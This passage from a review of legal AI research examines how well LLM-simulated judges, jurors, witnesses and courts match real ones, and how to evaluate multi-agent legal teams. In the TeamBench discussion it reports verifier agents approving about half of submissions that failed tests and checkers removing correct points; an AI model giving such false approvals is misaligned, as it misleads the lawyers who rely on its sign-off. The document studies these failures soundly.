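GPT-4o followed precedent only to a degree. It affirmed convictions 98% of the time when the precedent supported affirming, and still affirmed them 76% of the time when it supported reversing. Students affirmed about 60%. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leans towards affirming because most real appeals end that way. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so neither result breaks a legal rule.

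The judges affirmed more often when the precedent supported reversing (86%) than when it supported affirming (65%). An exact simulation of them would reproduce this pattern, which may be an accident of the small sample. Three judges recorded a vote to reverse but gave reasons for affirming, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes. GPT-4o made no such mistakes, but the judges worked under a time limit.

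None of this appears in the written reasons, where no judge, student or run of GPT-4o mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges cited it in 61% of theirs. Comparing only the texts of judgments would therefore miss the factor that best separated the judges from the model.

### Why 100 runs are not 100 judges

The 100 GPT-4o decisions came from one model run with different random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices it makes while writing. Differences between the decisions therefore reflect chance in the choice of words, rather than the careers and convictions that lead human judges to differ. More runs would measure GPT-4o more precisely, but they would not represent more decision-makers. Posner and Saran accordingly treat their significance tests as a measure of how consistently one model responds, not as evidence about a population of AI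 judges.

When the team later reran the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. The overall effects of precedent and sympathy stayed about the same, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single verdict.

### Can a prompt turn the model into a federal judge?

Posner and Saran tried several ways to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges. In one, they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges (last column of the table). It predicted nearly the same affirmance rate for every version, while the real rate ranged from 40% to 100%. The predictions are still excellent by the second kind of evidence, because they average 71% and the real judges affirmed 74% of the time.

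Next, they told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. Sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. The average gap between GPT-4o and the judges shrank slightly, from 21 to 18 percentage points, because GPT-4o stopped responding to precedent.

GPT-4o could describe other styles of judging. After reading a classic article in which five fictional judges disagree about a case of cannibalism, it predicted that two would affirm the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it affirmed every time. As a "legal realist", someone who thinks judges respond to more than formal rules, it gave policy reasons for the same result.

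GPT-4o showed a sympathy effect under only one prompt, which asked it to play a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right. It agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges were more lenient towards him. Posner and Saran say this prompt brought GPT-4o closer to the judges in a critical way, but the effect they describe ran in the opposite direction.

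The GPT-4o experiment is now old, since Posner and Saran first posted it as a working paper in January 2025. They later ran 14 tests with other models and settings, and in 12 of them the model was closer to the students than to the judges. Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but resembled neither group, since its affirmance rates differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by about 60.

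Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1. At one temperature setting, its rates were within seven points of the judges' on average, and it responded to both sympathy and precedent. At a slightly lower setting, sympathy had no effect and precedent had the opposite of the expected effect. With so many tests, one close match may be chance, and a user could not rely on a resemblance that disappears with a small change in randomness.

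Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that these models noticed subtle cues because they could read the full documents, while GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. This explanation does not fit the design well, because the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

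### A road accident and 61 judges

Because US federal judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann that used an ordinary road accident. A passenger is badly injured while a friend is driving, and her non-economic losses come to $750,000. Kansas law would cap damages for those losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

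A judge in Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A judge in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment takes to be the state where both people live. Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the location and which party deserved more sympathy. Their 61 federal judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, which is close to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time.

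GPT-5 would therefore be a poor stand-in for these judges, however well it applies the law. A lawyer who rehearsed in front of it would learn that the stronger legal argument always wins, but about half the real judges decided against that argument. Only some older models without built-in reasoning were slightly worse than the judges at following the law, so improving the models has widened the gap between them and the judges.

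In the road accident case, neither GPT-5 nor the 61 judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so the model matched the people on that point. But the result also makes the earlier sympathy effect look less like a general trait of judges. An accurate simulation would have to reproduce that effect in the war crimes case but not in the road accident case, and two experiments are not enough to establish when to expect it.

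### SimCourt: simulated lawyers who win every time

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares whole simulated criminal trials with real ones, whereas the comparisons described so far involve a single decision on a written file. In its system, SimCourt, models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and court clerk through five stages. The team took recordings of 20 real trials, each on a different charge, from a public Chinese website and simulated the same cases. The recordings averaged 37 minutes.

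Three legal experts read the real and simulated records in random order, without being told which was which. They compared the records on 30 aspects of the work of the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer. Overall, they preferred the simulated judge in 95% of the 20 cases and the simulated prosecutor and defence lawyer in all of them.

The simulated prosecutors did worst on lawful questioning, where the experts rated them better than the real prosecutor in 40% of cases, equal in 45% and worse in 15%. In one example, the real prosecutor asked whether the defendant's earlier statements were true, while the simulated one asked leading questions. The real judge also had the defendant check a signed statement, which the simulated judge did not do.

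Zhang and colleagues treat the high preference rates as a success. The rates may reflect the quality of the simulated speeches, but they are evidence against realism. If simulated lawyers behaved like real ones, experts would prefer each about equally often or see no difference. A simulated lawyer that wins 20 times out of 20 is easy to tell apart from a real one. In another example, the real defence lawyer briefly accepted the charge and asked for probation, while the simulated one cited a psychiatric report and argued for no more than six months. A student who practised against SimCourt would meet opponents better prepared than many real lawyers.

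The team also dropped "no difference" votes before looking for a majority, which exaggerates the simulation's wins because one expert who preferred it could outvote two who saw no difference. The high agreement the team reports, a kappa of 0.833, covers only whether the simulation was at least as good as the real trial, not whether it was better.

Zhang and colleagues compared SimCourt's sentences with those of real courts in 200 other cases. Its prison terms fell within the correct statutory range in 88.0% of cases, compared with 87.0% when the same system did not act out the trial, a difference of two cases. Acting out the trial improved other parts of the sentence more, raising accuracy from 50.5% to 73.0% on whether to grant probation and from 68.0% to 83.5% on fines.

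### When the case file contains the answer

DeepSeek-V3 extracted the charges and evidence for those 200 cases from finished judgments, legal experts refined the details, and the same model then played the roles in the simulation. Judges write their judgments after deciding the case, so the text reflects the decision. This weakness is common in simulations based on court records.

Suppose two witnesses disagree about who started a fight. The judge believes the one who blames the defendant, convicts him and writes that "the defendant struck first". If a researcher deletes the verdict to simulate the case but keeps that sentence, the file still contains the most important part of the answer. The simulated judge no longer has to decide which witness to believe, and the simulated defence lawyer has little to argue about.

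Wu describes the effect in AgentsCourt, a Chinese court simulation built on judgments. The facts in the file were already so conclusive that many defendants did little but apologize round after round. The same leakage of the court's findings helps explain why Civil Court Simulation matched real judgments less well when it wasn't given the facts the real court had established.

The leak raises absolute accuracy more than it distorts comparisons between methods, because every method reads the same file. It may even hide some of the value of a simulated trial, since arguing over evidence cannot help much if the file already contains the answer.

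Published cases can also leak because the judgment may be in a model's training data. SimCourt's team kept the test cases out of its search tool, but this does not remove them from the training data. Posner and Saran cite this risk as one reason for using a controlled experiment. They also asked GPT-4o which study had used their materials, and it could not identify the study.

Using pretrial filings would avoid the first leak, and using undecided cases would avoid both. The SimCourt sentencing test used cases that had already been decided, so it is not evidence of the fifth kind.

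### WitnessSim: which testimony is real?

Witnesses are hard to simulate because there is no legally correct answer to aim for. Vetticaden and colleagues based the simulated witnesses in WitnessSim on 300 transcripts, drawn at random from 1,169 in the US litigation over prescription opioids. Three lawyers then compared the real witness's answers with WitnessSim's, without being told which were real, and chose the more plausible set. Each saw some background, the preceding dialogue, the questioning lawyer's next four questions and both sets of four answers.

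| Evaluator | Preferred WitnessSim | Preferred the real testimony | Tie | Neither plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 15 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Senior litigator | 16 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Senior arbitration counsel | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

The first two lawyers had no clear preference, as you would expect if the simulation were realistic. The third, who has an engineering background and had worked on deposition simulators, chose the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases and never chose the simulation. Vetticaden and colleagues report the three lawyers' results separately and suggest that the third noticed traces of machine-written text.

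That result matters more than an average would because it shows that short extracts contain enough evidence to identify the simulation almost every time, even if most lawyers do not know what to look for. Users may also learn to spot the signs after many practice sessions. The senior litigator saw a later, adjusted version of the test, so the results are not fully comparable with those of the first two lawyers.

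Simulated testimony differs more visibly from real testimony over longer stretches. The researchers measured how signs of emotion rose and fell over a whole deposition. The correlation between real and simulated witnesses averaged 0.148, which is above chance but corresponds to only about 2% of the variation. Signs of emotion changed more smoothly and within a narrower range in the simulated witnesses. Since the emotion measure is experimental, this is better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

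Other tests checked whether simulated witnesses kept to their assigned characters. When a lawyer invited cooperative witnesses to accept personal blame, 297 of 300 avoided a full admission. When the lawyer built up to an admission over five questions, no witness accepted all five, but 27.3% resisted the first and mildest question, which was sooner than intended. Real witnesses did not face these questions, so the tests measure whether WitnessSim follows its design, not whether the design is realistic.

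The same model, Claude Sonnet 5, created the characters, played the witnesses and graded the answers, and the grading was not blind to which test was being graded. The researchers therefore marked a sample themselves. Agreement between their marks and the model's, corrected for chance, was 0.837 out of 1 on whether a witness had fully admitted blame, but only 0.311 on which of five ways the witness had responded and 0.160 on whether a talkative witness stayed focused. The researchers did not base their main claims on the least reliable scores, and the grader is validated for only some of the behaviour it scored.

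### Simulated jurors

Wu used JuryBench, the benchmark behind the earlier results on jurors' backgrounds, to test how a defendant's statement changes a verdict. GPT-5.4 generated the 500 cases, two defendants for each case, and the 12 jurors, and a practising lawyer reviewed the cases. Each of 20 models then played every juror, with and without the defendant's statement. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

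The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. Wu compares this with research on real juries, in which most jurors reportedly make up their minds early. After the statement, 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average, and some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt.

The only direct comparison with people is small. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. Their verdicts stayed the same 70% of the time and became slightly harsher on average, by 0.29 points on a 15-point scale. On the same cases, 16 of the 20 models also became harsher, but the models' average changes ranged from 0.50 points more lenient to 0.92 points harsher. With models spread so widely on both sides of the human average, some were bound to come close to it. A model could also match that average while disagreeing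 with people about which defendants deserve leniency.

JuryBench's main finding, that simulated jurors favour defendants who resemble them, has not been checked against human data. Nearly all 12 human participants described themselves as politically moderate, so Wu left background out of the human analysis. The instructions may also have encouraged the result, because they included the statement that the role's background "may affect your decision". Each simulated juror also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate and usually have to agree.

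*LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated an earlier experiment with human mock jurors, which gave it a firmer basis for comparison. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 judged sexual assault cases that varied in the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and other factors. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models showed the same psychological biases as people, but their responses varied less and they had a higher threshold for finding a defendant guilty. A lawyer who tested a defence on them could therefore underestimate both the risk of conviction and the range of views on a real jury.

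Models can also share a human bias but show it more or less strongly than people do. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five models for the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people see someone as more moral because they have been wronged. The effect was larger in the models than in people. The halo effect, in which one good quality improves judgements of everything else, was slightly smaller in the models, and much smaller when that quality was a prestigious credential. Results varied between models, so an adjustment that corrected one could make another worse.

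### Realistic questions and useful practice

A training simulation has to make people practise the right skills, but it does not have to be realistic in every respect. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* tests models on 62 cases that the US Supreme Court heard in the first half of 2024. The models received the facts, the legal question, the argument so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to produce that justice's next remark.

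Human evaluators then chose the more realistic remark from each pair. Four of the eight simulators had higher win rates than the real justices. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools won 55.6% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the real remarks. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the simulators are superior. Real justices also make neutral comments about procedure, which look dull next to a pointed legal question, and none of the evaluators had argued before an appeal court. As with SimCourt, people may prefer a simulation because it leaves out the ordinary parts of real proceedings.

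The simulated justices were far less convincing when the advocate misbehaved. They objected to blatant breaches of courtroom manners less than 40% of the time. When the advocate made provocative political remarks or conceded the case and argued for the other side, they objected less than 10% of the time. Yet their ordinary questions were more combative in tone than those of the real justices.

To measure usefulness, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the simulated questions raised the legal issues that came up in the real hearing. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of them. When a question had to address every part of an issue to count, the best simulator covered only 41%. Each simulator produced questions for all nine justices three times over, so an advocate who ran a single session would probably meet fewer of the issues.

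Another problem with the issue-coverage ranking is that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, graded which issues each question covered, and its own prompted version came first. Human evaluators ranked that version seventh of eight for realism and noticed that it often confused which side the advocate represented. Its questions may still be useful for finding issues, but another grader would have to confirm this.

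Realism and usefulness can also conflict. Prompting the models to criticize logical errors made them more combative and better at catching flawed arguments. The best models caught more than 80% of the examples in seven of ten types of flaw, though all of them had trouble with misused numbers and samples. A real justice might let some flawed arguments pass, but an advocate preparing for a hearing would want to know about them.

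WitnessSim's training tests raise the opposite worry, that practice may be too easy. A fixed series of questions got a substantive answer from 97.7% of simulated hostile witnesses, nearly all of whom stayed hostile in tone. Vetticaden and colleagues see this as a sign that good technique works without making every witness cooperative. But they do not report how often the same questions work on real hostile witnesses. If the real rate is much lower, trainees could come away overconfident.

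Neither WitnessSim nor Zhang and colleagues have measured whether practice with a simulator improves a lawyer's performance. That would require comparing people who trained on the simulator with people who prepared in other ways, ideally in front of judges or witnesses who did not know how each person had prepared.

### Prompts, repeated runs and other models

A match between simulated and real people means little if it depends on one wording of the prompt. Posner and Saran review several studies of this problem. In one, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of legal disputes. Even at temperature 0, the models often gave different answers to the same question, and some did so on up to half of the questions. Choi found in experiments that answers also depend heavily on the prompt's phrasing and the model used.

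These studies used older models. GPT-5's perfect record in the road accident case suggests that newer models are more consistent, at least when the law gives a clear answer. Posner and Saran report that their results largely held with other prompts and models. But consistency is also a problem for a simulation, because real judges disagree with each other.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less, which is an advantage if the aim is equal treatment. But the study measures accuracy against the judges' average, so a model that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly without reproducing the judges' disagreement. That disagreement matters to a defendant deciding whether to plead guilty, who needs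 to know how harsh the harshest likely judge would be.

Simulations with several participants have more sources of instability. In J1-Envs, GPT-4o's scores as a judge depended partly on which model played the other roles. A validation result therefore applies to a particular combination of models and prompts, and a team that upgrades one of them would have to repeat the validation.

### Should a simulated judge match real judges or the law?

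The judges in the road accident experiment departed from the law about half the time, by Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error. Whether a simulated judge should depart from it as often depends partly on what judges are for, and people disagree about that.

Formalists hold that judges should apply the rules as they stand. On this view, GPT-5 did better than the 61 judges, and a simulation that matched their decisions would repeat their mistakes. Some of the judges' departures from the rules seem to have been mistakes, since University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

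Legal realists reply that judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons, such as avoiding an outcome that almost everyone would find unjust, and that these departures help the law develop and keep the public's trust. South Dakota law gives judges some discretion, so a judge who applied the "wrong" state's law may have been using it. Posner and Saran accept that they cannot distinguish these cases from real mistakes under their definition of an error.

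They also discuss a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted this better than the judges did, and following it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered how serious the crime was. A formalist would see this as disobeying the statute, while a realist would see it as softening a law that the public might not accept.

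In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it. They reason that if GPT-4o were a better judge than the professionals, students would be too, which hardly anyone believes. The argument is weaker than they suggest, because the experiment tested only how well a precedent was followed under laboratory conditions. Students could be better than judges at that and still be worse at most of what judges do, including running a hearing and deciding whom to believe.

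Real judges, including their errors and disagreements, are the right comparison for a simulated judge used in rehearsal or research, because the simulation is meant to reproduce how judges behave. A model that decides real cases or advises a court is meant to get the law right, and real decisions are a doubtful standard for that because they can be biased. Using one score for both purposes causes problems. SimCourt's experts, for instance, rated how well the lawyers performed, and the team used the result to support a claim about simulating trials.

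### Why so few comparisons with real people exist

Judges seldom take part in experiments. *The Judge Variable* (2025) calls it impractical to recruit them for a controlled test of consistency, because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent or subjective. Posner and Saran recruited no judges themselves, and could compare GPT-4o with 31 judges only because Spamann and Klöhn had published the data and materials from their experiment. The number of such experiments limits what researchers can test this way.

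Records of what people say in court are the main alternative, and researchers use whatever is available. The moot court study uses Supreme Court transcripts because they are public and of high quality, although the Court's hearings differ from those of other appeal courts. WitnessSim relies on one group of opioid cases that a university library has put online. SimCourt had to transcribe and proofread video recordings, which helps explain why it compared only 20 trials. None of the three covers routine hearings in lower courts, where most people encounter the legal system.

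Simulated jurors are even harder to check, because of the missing profiles that Wu describes. Researchers can recruit mock jurors, as in the experiment that Sun and colleagues repeated, but they cannot easily compare a simulated juror with someone who sat on a real jury. Simulated consultations between lawyers and clients are also hard to check, because real ones are usually confidential.

*The Judge Variable* proposes a way around the shortage of judges. It trains one model on the past decisions of each identified judge and another on similar cases from many judges, then compares their answers to the same case. This could be an inexpensive way to study differences between judges, but the simulated judges replace the experiment that would validate them. The models would first have to predict new rulings by the judges they imitate.

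## How can one tell whether several legal agents work well together?

Simulated courts give their agents separate roles because real courts have them. Some legal AI systems also divide ordinary work among agents, with one looking up the law, another drafting and a third checking the draft. The fourth gap Liu and colleagues identified is that researchers rarely assess the coherence of such a team's workflow or the coordination and consistency between its agents.

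### How a confused team can get the right answer

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, had three copies of GPT-5-mini discuss whether a clause in a privacy policy covers Wi-Fi location data. The clause covers any information that indicates a device's position, so the answer is yes. One agent voted yes, wrongly claiming that the clause mentioned mobile phone numbers. Another voted no, wrongly claiming that it ruled out collecting personal information. Only the third agent reasoned from the text, but the team still got the right answer by two votes to one.

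A team may also do better than one agent only because it uses more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed earlier results for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%. A majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7%, so the improvement came from collecting five answers, and the debate reduced it.

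### Measuring a contract review

Suppose that three agents revise a supply contract for the buyer. A researcher lists problems, a drafter rewrites the clauses, and a checker corrects the draft. *RCBSF*, a 2026 system for revising contracts, similarly pairs a revising agent with a verifying agent. In the supply contract example, an evaluator can count each of the three neglected properties. The figures below are invented.

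| Property | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow coherence | Facts lost at handover | 5 of the researcher's 20 points never reach the draft |
| Agent coordination | Errors the checker corrects | 6 of 10 |
| Agent coordination | Correct points the checker wrongly removes | 2 of 40 |
| Inter-agent consistency | Contradictions left in the final text | 1, because two clauses give different notice periods |

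The checker's two counts need to be read together, because a checker that deleted everything would leave no errors. In the example, the draft has 40 correct points out of 50, and checking raises this to 44. If a better drafter got 48 of the 50 right, a checker with the same rates would correct about one error and remove two or three correct points, making the contract worse.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the break-even point in debates, and it also works for this checker:

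Break-even accuracy = correction rate / (correction rate + spoiling rate) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

Above 92%, this checker does more harm than good, if all points matter equally.

Evaluators should interpret consistency more carefully, because agents that argue for opposite sides are supposed to disagree. They should count only contradictions that the final text leaves unresolved. Agents can also agree because they share a mistake. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) discusses this problem in settings such as the search for evidence in lawsuits, where a lawyer may see only the documents that the agents pass on. If all the agents overlook the same kind of document, the lawyer will not find out without checking some of the rejected ones.

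### Methods from outside law

Software researchers have already measured some of these quantities. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits tasks, mostly in programming, between a planner, an executor and a verifier, which correspond roughly to the researcher, drafter and checker. Access controls keep the roles apart. The planner can read the full requirements but not edit the work, the executor sees only a brief, and the verifier approves or rejects the result.

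The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical details on average, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and their results. The true loss may be smaller, because an executor can act on a detail without repeating it. When verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed automatic tests. In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

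Final scores did not show how the agents divided the work. When only the prompts assigned the roles, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under access controls. Pass rates did not differ significantly between the two setups.

Kim and colleagues also measure how much of the information that one role lacks reaches the final work:

Teamwork Necessity Index = (team − restricted agent) / (unrestricted agent − restricted agent)

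Suppose one agent with the whole file scores 80 on the contract, another without the researcher's material scores 40, and the team scores 70. The index is (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.75, so the team has recovered three quarters of the points lost without that material.

They report that teams beat a single agent by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, but trailed it by 7 to 10 points on the three fifths where the single agent scored highest. Some of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because a single agent's worst results include some bad luck and almost any second attempt at those tasks would look like an improvement. Across all tasks, teams led by only half a point, which was not statistically significant.

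To find where a team went wrong, *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) calculates separate pass rates for individual agents, for subtasks in which every agent involved must pass, and for whole tasks. A legal version would need a reference answer for each agent's step, and lawyers would take much longer to write all of these than to write a single reference answer for the final contract.

An audit of multi-agent benchmarks from May 2026, part of Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, proposes four dimensions:

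- task success
- parallelism efficiency, such as the time saved by working simultaneously
- collaboration quality, such as how many messages repeat earlier ones
- protocol overhead, such as the share of tokens spent on coordination, and how far errors spread

Most benchmarks in the audit reported only task success, and no open benchmark covered all four dimensions. Zhang argues that success scores alone "reward compute, not coordination". The audit covers selected papers tagged by hand, so it does not show how common the problem is across the field.

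The error amplification ratio, which measures how errors spread, suits legal work well. If the research agent misreads a liability cap and this causes four later mistakes, the ratio is four. Parallelism matters less, since the drafting agent often has to wait for the research agent.

### MASLegalBench: teams or extra context?

*MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a legal benchmark built specifically for multi-agent systems. It uses 15 penalty notices from the UK data protection regulator, averaging 60 pages each, which the paper calls court cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 turned the regulator's findings into 950 questions, 647 of them yes/no and 303 with four options. For example, one question is whether the charity Birthlink broke the law by failing to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the correct answer is yes.

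Three students with legal backgrounds or research experience checked 30 questions. On average, they rated 92% as faithful to the source, but one rated only 80% as faithful.

The tasks follow the scheme of issue, rule, application and conclusion, with common sense as an added step. Four agents are meant to supply facts, legal rules, links between the two, and common-sense inferences. A coordinating model then answers the question. In the Birthlink case, for instance, the agents would need the reporting rule, the dates, and the fact that Birthlink controlled the data.

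In the experiments, however, the "agents" for facts and rules are just passages from the notices. DeepSeek-V3.1 extracts the links and inferences. A search system then picks one, three or five passages from this material for the coordinating model, which gives the answer. The agents do not question or correct each other.

Jing and colleagues tested eight combinations of agents with five coordinating models and two search methods. Three combinations were baselines that used only source passages, and the other five included material from at least one working agent. Those five took 44 of the 60 first and second places, compared with the 37 or 38 expected by chance if all eight combinations were equally good. Jing and colleagues present this result as evidence that their designs work, but the five took 19 of the 30 first places, almost exactly the number expected by chance.

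The results also depend on the search method. Combinations that included working agents won 14 of 15 comparisons with keyword search, but plain source text won 10 of 15 with search by meaning. Every model scored highest with search by meaning and five passages, the setting in the table below.

| Coordinating model | Best with source text only | Best with a working agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
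| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 86.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.3% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.0% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 64.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

Four of the five models did best with plain source text, although the differences are small. The agents' material seems to have helped mainly when the search was weak.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored as low as 24.0%, well below the 42.0% expected from guessing. Jing and colleagues attribute such results to refusals when the context was insufficient. But refusals cannot fully explain this score, because the model refused only 22.3% of the questions in that setting and answered just 31% of the rest correctly.

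MASLegalBench therefore measures how accurately one model answers when given different supporting material. It also reports how often different combinations lead to the same answer, but this compares whole set-ups, not agents within a team. It doesn't address the fourth gap because it can't show whether a fact was lost when one agent handed work to another, or whether one agent caught another's mistake.

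### Legal teams in 2026

Steging and colleagues compared three team designs against a single call to GPT-5-mini on 1,250 yes/no questions, 1,000 of them legal. In the first design, three agents answer, revise their answers twice and vote. In the second, a plaintiff and a defendant argue before a judge. In the third, one agent defends its answer against four critics, all played by a single model. The designs used about 9, 4 and 3.5 calls per question, respectively.

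None of the teams performed significantly better than the single call, as the extra calls mostly replaced some errors with others. Each team's answer differed from the single call's on roughly 7.5% to 10% of questions, and the team was right in 43% to 52% of those cases.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in both directions. Its agents debated whether articles of Japanese law support a given statement, using 73 to 109 bar exam questions from each of three years. The table compares the average accuracy of a vote among three separate answers with that of three agents that debate until they agree.

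| Model | Vote among three answers | Debate to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% |

Voting was a weak baseline because Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers nearly identical. The debates also used more computation. Despite these advantages, debate did worse than voting with Llama, which is strong evidence that discussion can do harm. Nguyen and colleagues say that weak agents endorsed each other's mistakes. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, adding agents helped slightly, but adding rounds of discussion lowered accuracy.

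Both studies score final answers. To test the explanation directly, one could count how many correct first answers became wrong during the discussion and how many wrong ones were corrected.

### A single agent with equal computation

To test whether agents benefit from working together, an evaluator needs to compare the team with a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, cost, time, number of independent attempts, and use of tools. These rarely all match, but the comparison can still support some conclusions. If the single agent did at least as well with no more of the resources being compared, the test shows no benefit from coordination. The team can be credited with a gain only if it outperforms a single agent that used at least as much of them.

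Across nine studies of multi-agent systems, a team of agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when it was compared with a combination of several independent answers instead.

Counting calls can understate what a team uses, because agents also read each other's messages. If each of *K* agents reads the others' latest answers in every round after the first, a debate of *T* rounds uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

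KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With three agents, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt (*r* = 0.5), the result is 9 + 6 = 15, so the nine calls use as many tokens as 15 separate answers. For a long contract with short comments, *r* is close to zero and the result is close to nine.

Evaluators can't take a majority vote among contracts, so they could compare the team with a single agent that drafts, rereads and revises until it has used the same budget as the team. A second baseline could produce several independent drafts and use one final call to choose between them or combine them. Both baselines need the same documents and tools as the team.

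*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. The paper's theory predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. A large contract file might be such a case, but a test on legal tasks would have to confirm it.

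Using the same model for a single agent and a team is not enough to make the comparison fair. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks, using the same model throughout each run. This removes differences between models, but a team can still make more calls than a single agent.

### Is the gain larger than the noise?

Suppose a team of agents and a single agent review the same contracts with equal computation, and lawyers score each review out of 100. The team scores 3 points higher on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the average difference is 4 divided by the square root of the number of contracts.

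With 16 contracts, the standard error is 1 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points, so the gain is clear. With four contracts, the standard error is 2 and the interval runs from about −3.4 to 9.4, so the team may be worse. Reviewing the same four contracts four times each would not give 16 independent pairs.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) measured how much scores differ when coordination can have no effect. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and handled customer requests for a simulated shop. A coordination system recorded failed attempts so that later attempts could avoid the same mistakes. On the first attempt the record was empty, so the set-ups with and without the system were equivalent.

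Their scores still differed by 10 percentage points over 100 tasks, but did not differ at all in a second run on the same tasks. Across both runs, the difference was 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The difference between two versions of the coordination system was 18 points in the first run, which looked statistically significant, but −3 points in the second.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared this range, which they call a noise floor, with ten published gains from coordination. Seven were below 12 points. The ten gains come from only eight papers and involve other models and tasks, so the comparison does not refute any of them. The noise also varies by setting, and in a smaller test with airline customers the first-attempt differences were about zero. A legal benchmark would therefore have to measure its own noise floor by running equivalent set-ups more than once.

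Pass/fail scoring requires many more tasks than the contract example suggests, because each result can only be 0 or 100. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 1,000 paired tasks, while 10 points would take about 250 and 15 points 110. If legal tasks vary as much, a set the size of Harvey's private one, which has 120 tasks, could reliably detect only gains of about 15 points or more.

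They also recommend reporting separate results for tasks where the coordination system had something to act on. For a contract checker, those are the drafts with errors. But an evaluator must also include error-free drafts, or the test will miss some cases where the checker removes correct points.

### If the contract is good, does the teamwork matter?

A client who receives a sound contract has little reason to care how many facts the researcher lost. Some of those facts may have been irrelevant, and the researcher may have been right to leave them out. Busy teams can also score higher than efficient ones on coordination metrics, and measuring coordination costs money that could pay lawyers to check more finished contracts. The quality and price of the final work may well be enough to choose between two products.

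Legal work adds three reasons to examine how the agents in a team work together. The first is responsibility, since Liu and colleagues suggest that policy could require a human lawyer to sign off on agents' work. That lawyer needs to know whether the checking agent reliably catches faulty drafts. If it approves half of them, its approval gives false reassurance even when the current draft is sound.

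The second reason is to trace errors. If a contract lacks a liability cap, the researcher may have missed the issue, the drafter may have ignored it, or the checker may have deleted the clause. Each fault needs a different fix, but the final text looks the same in all three cases.

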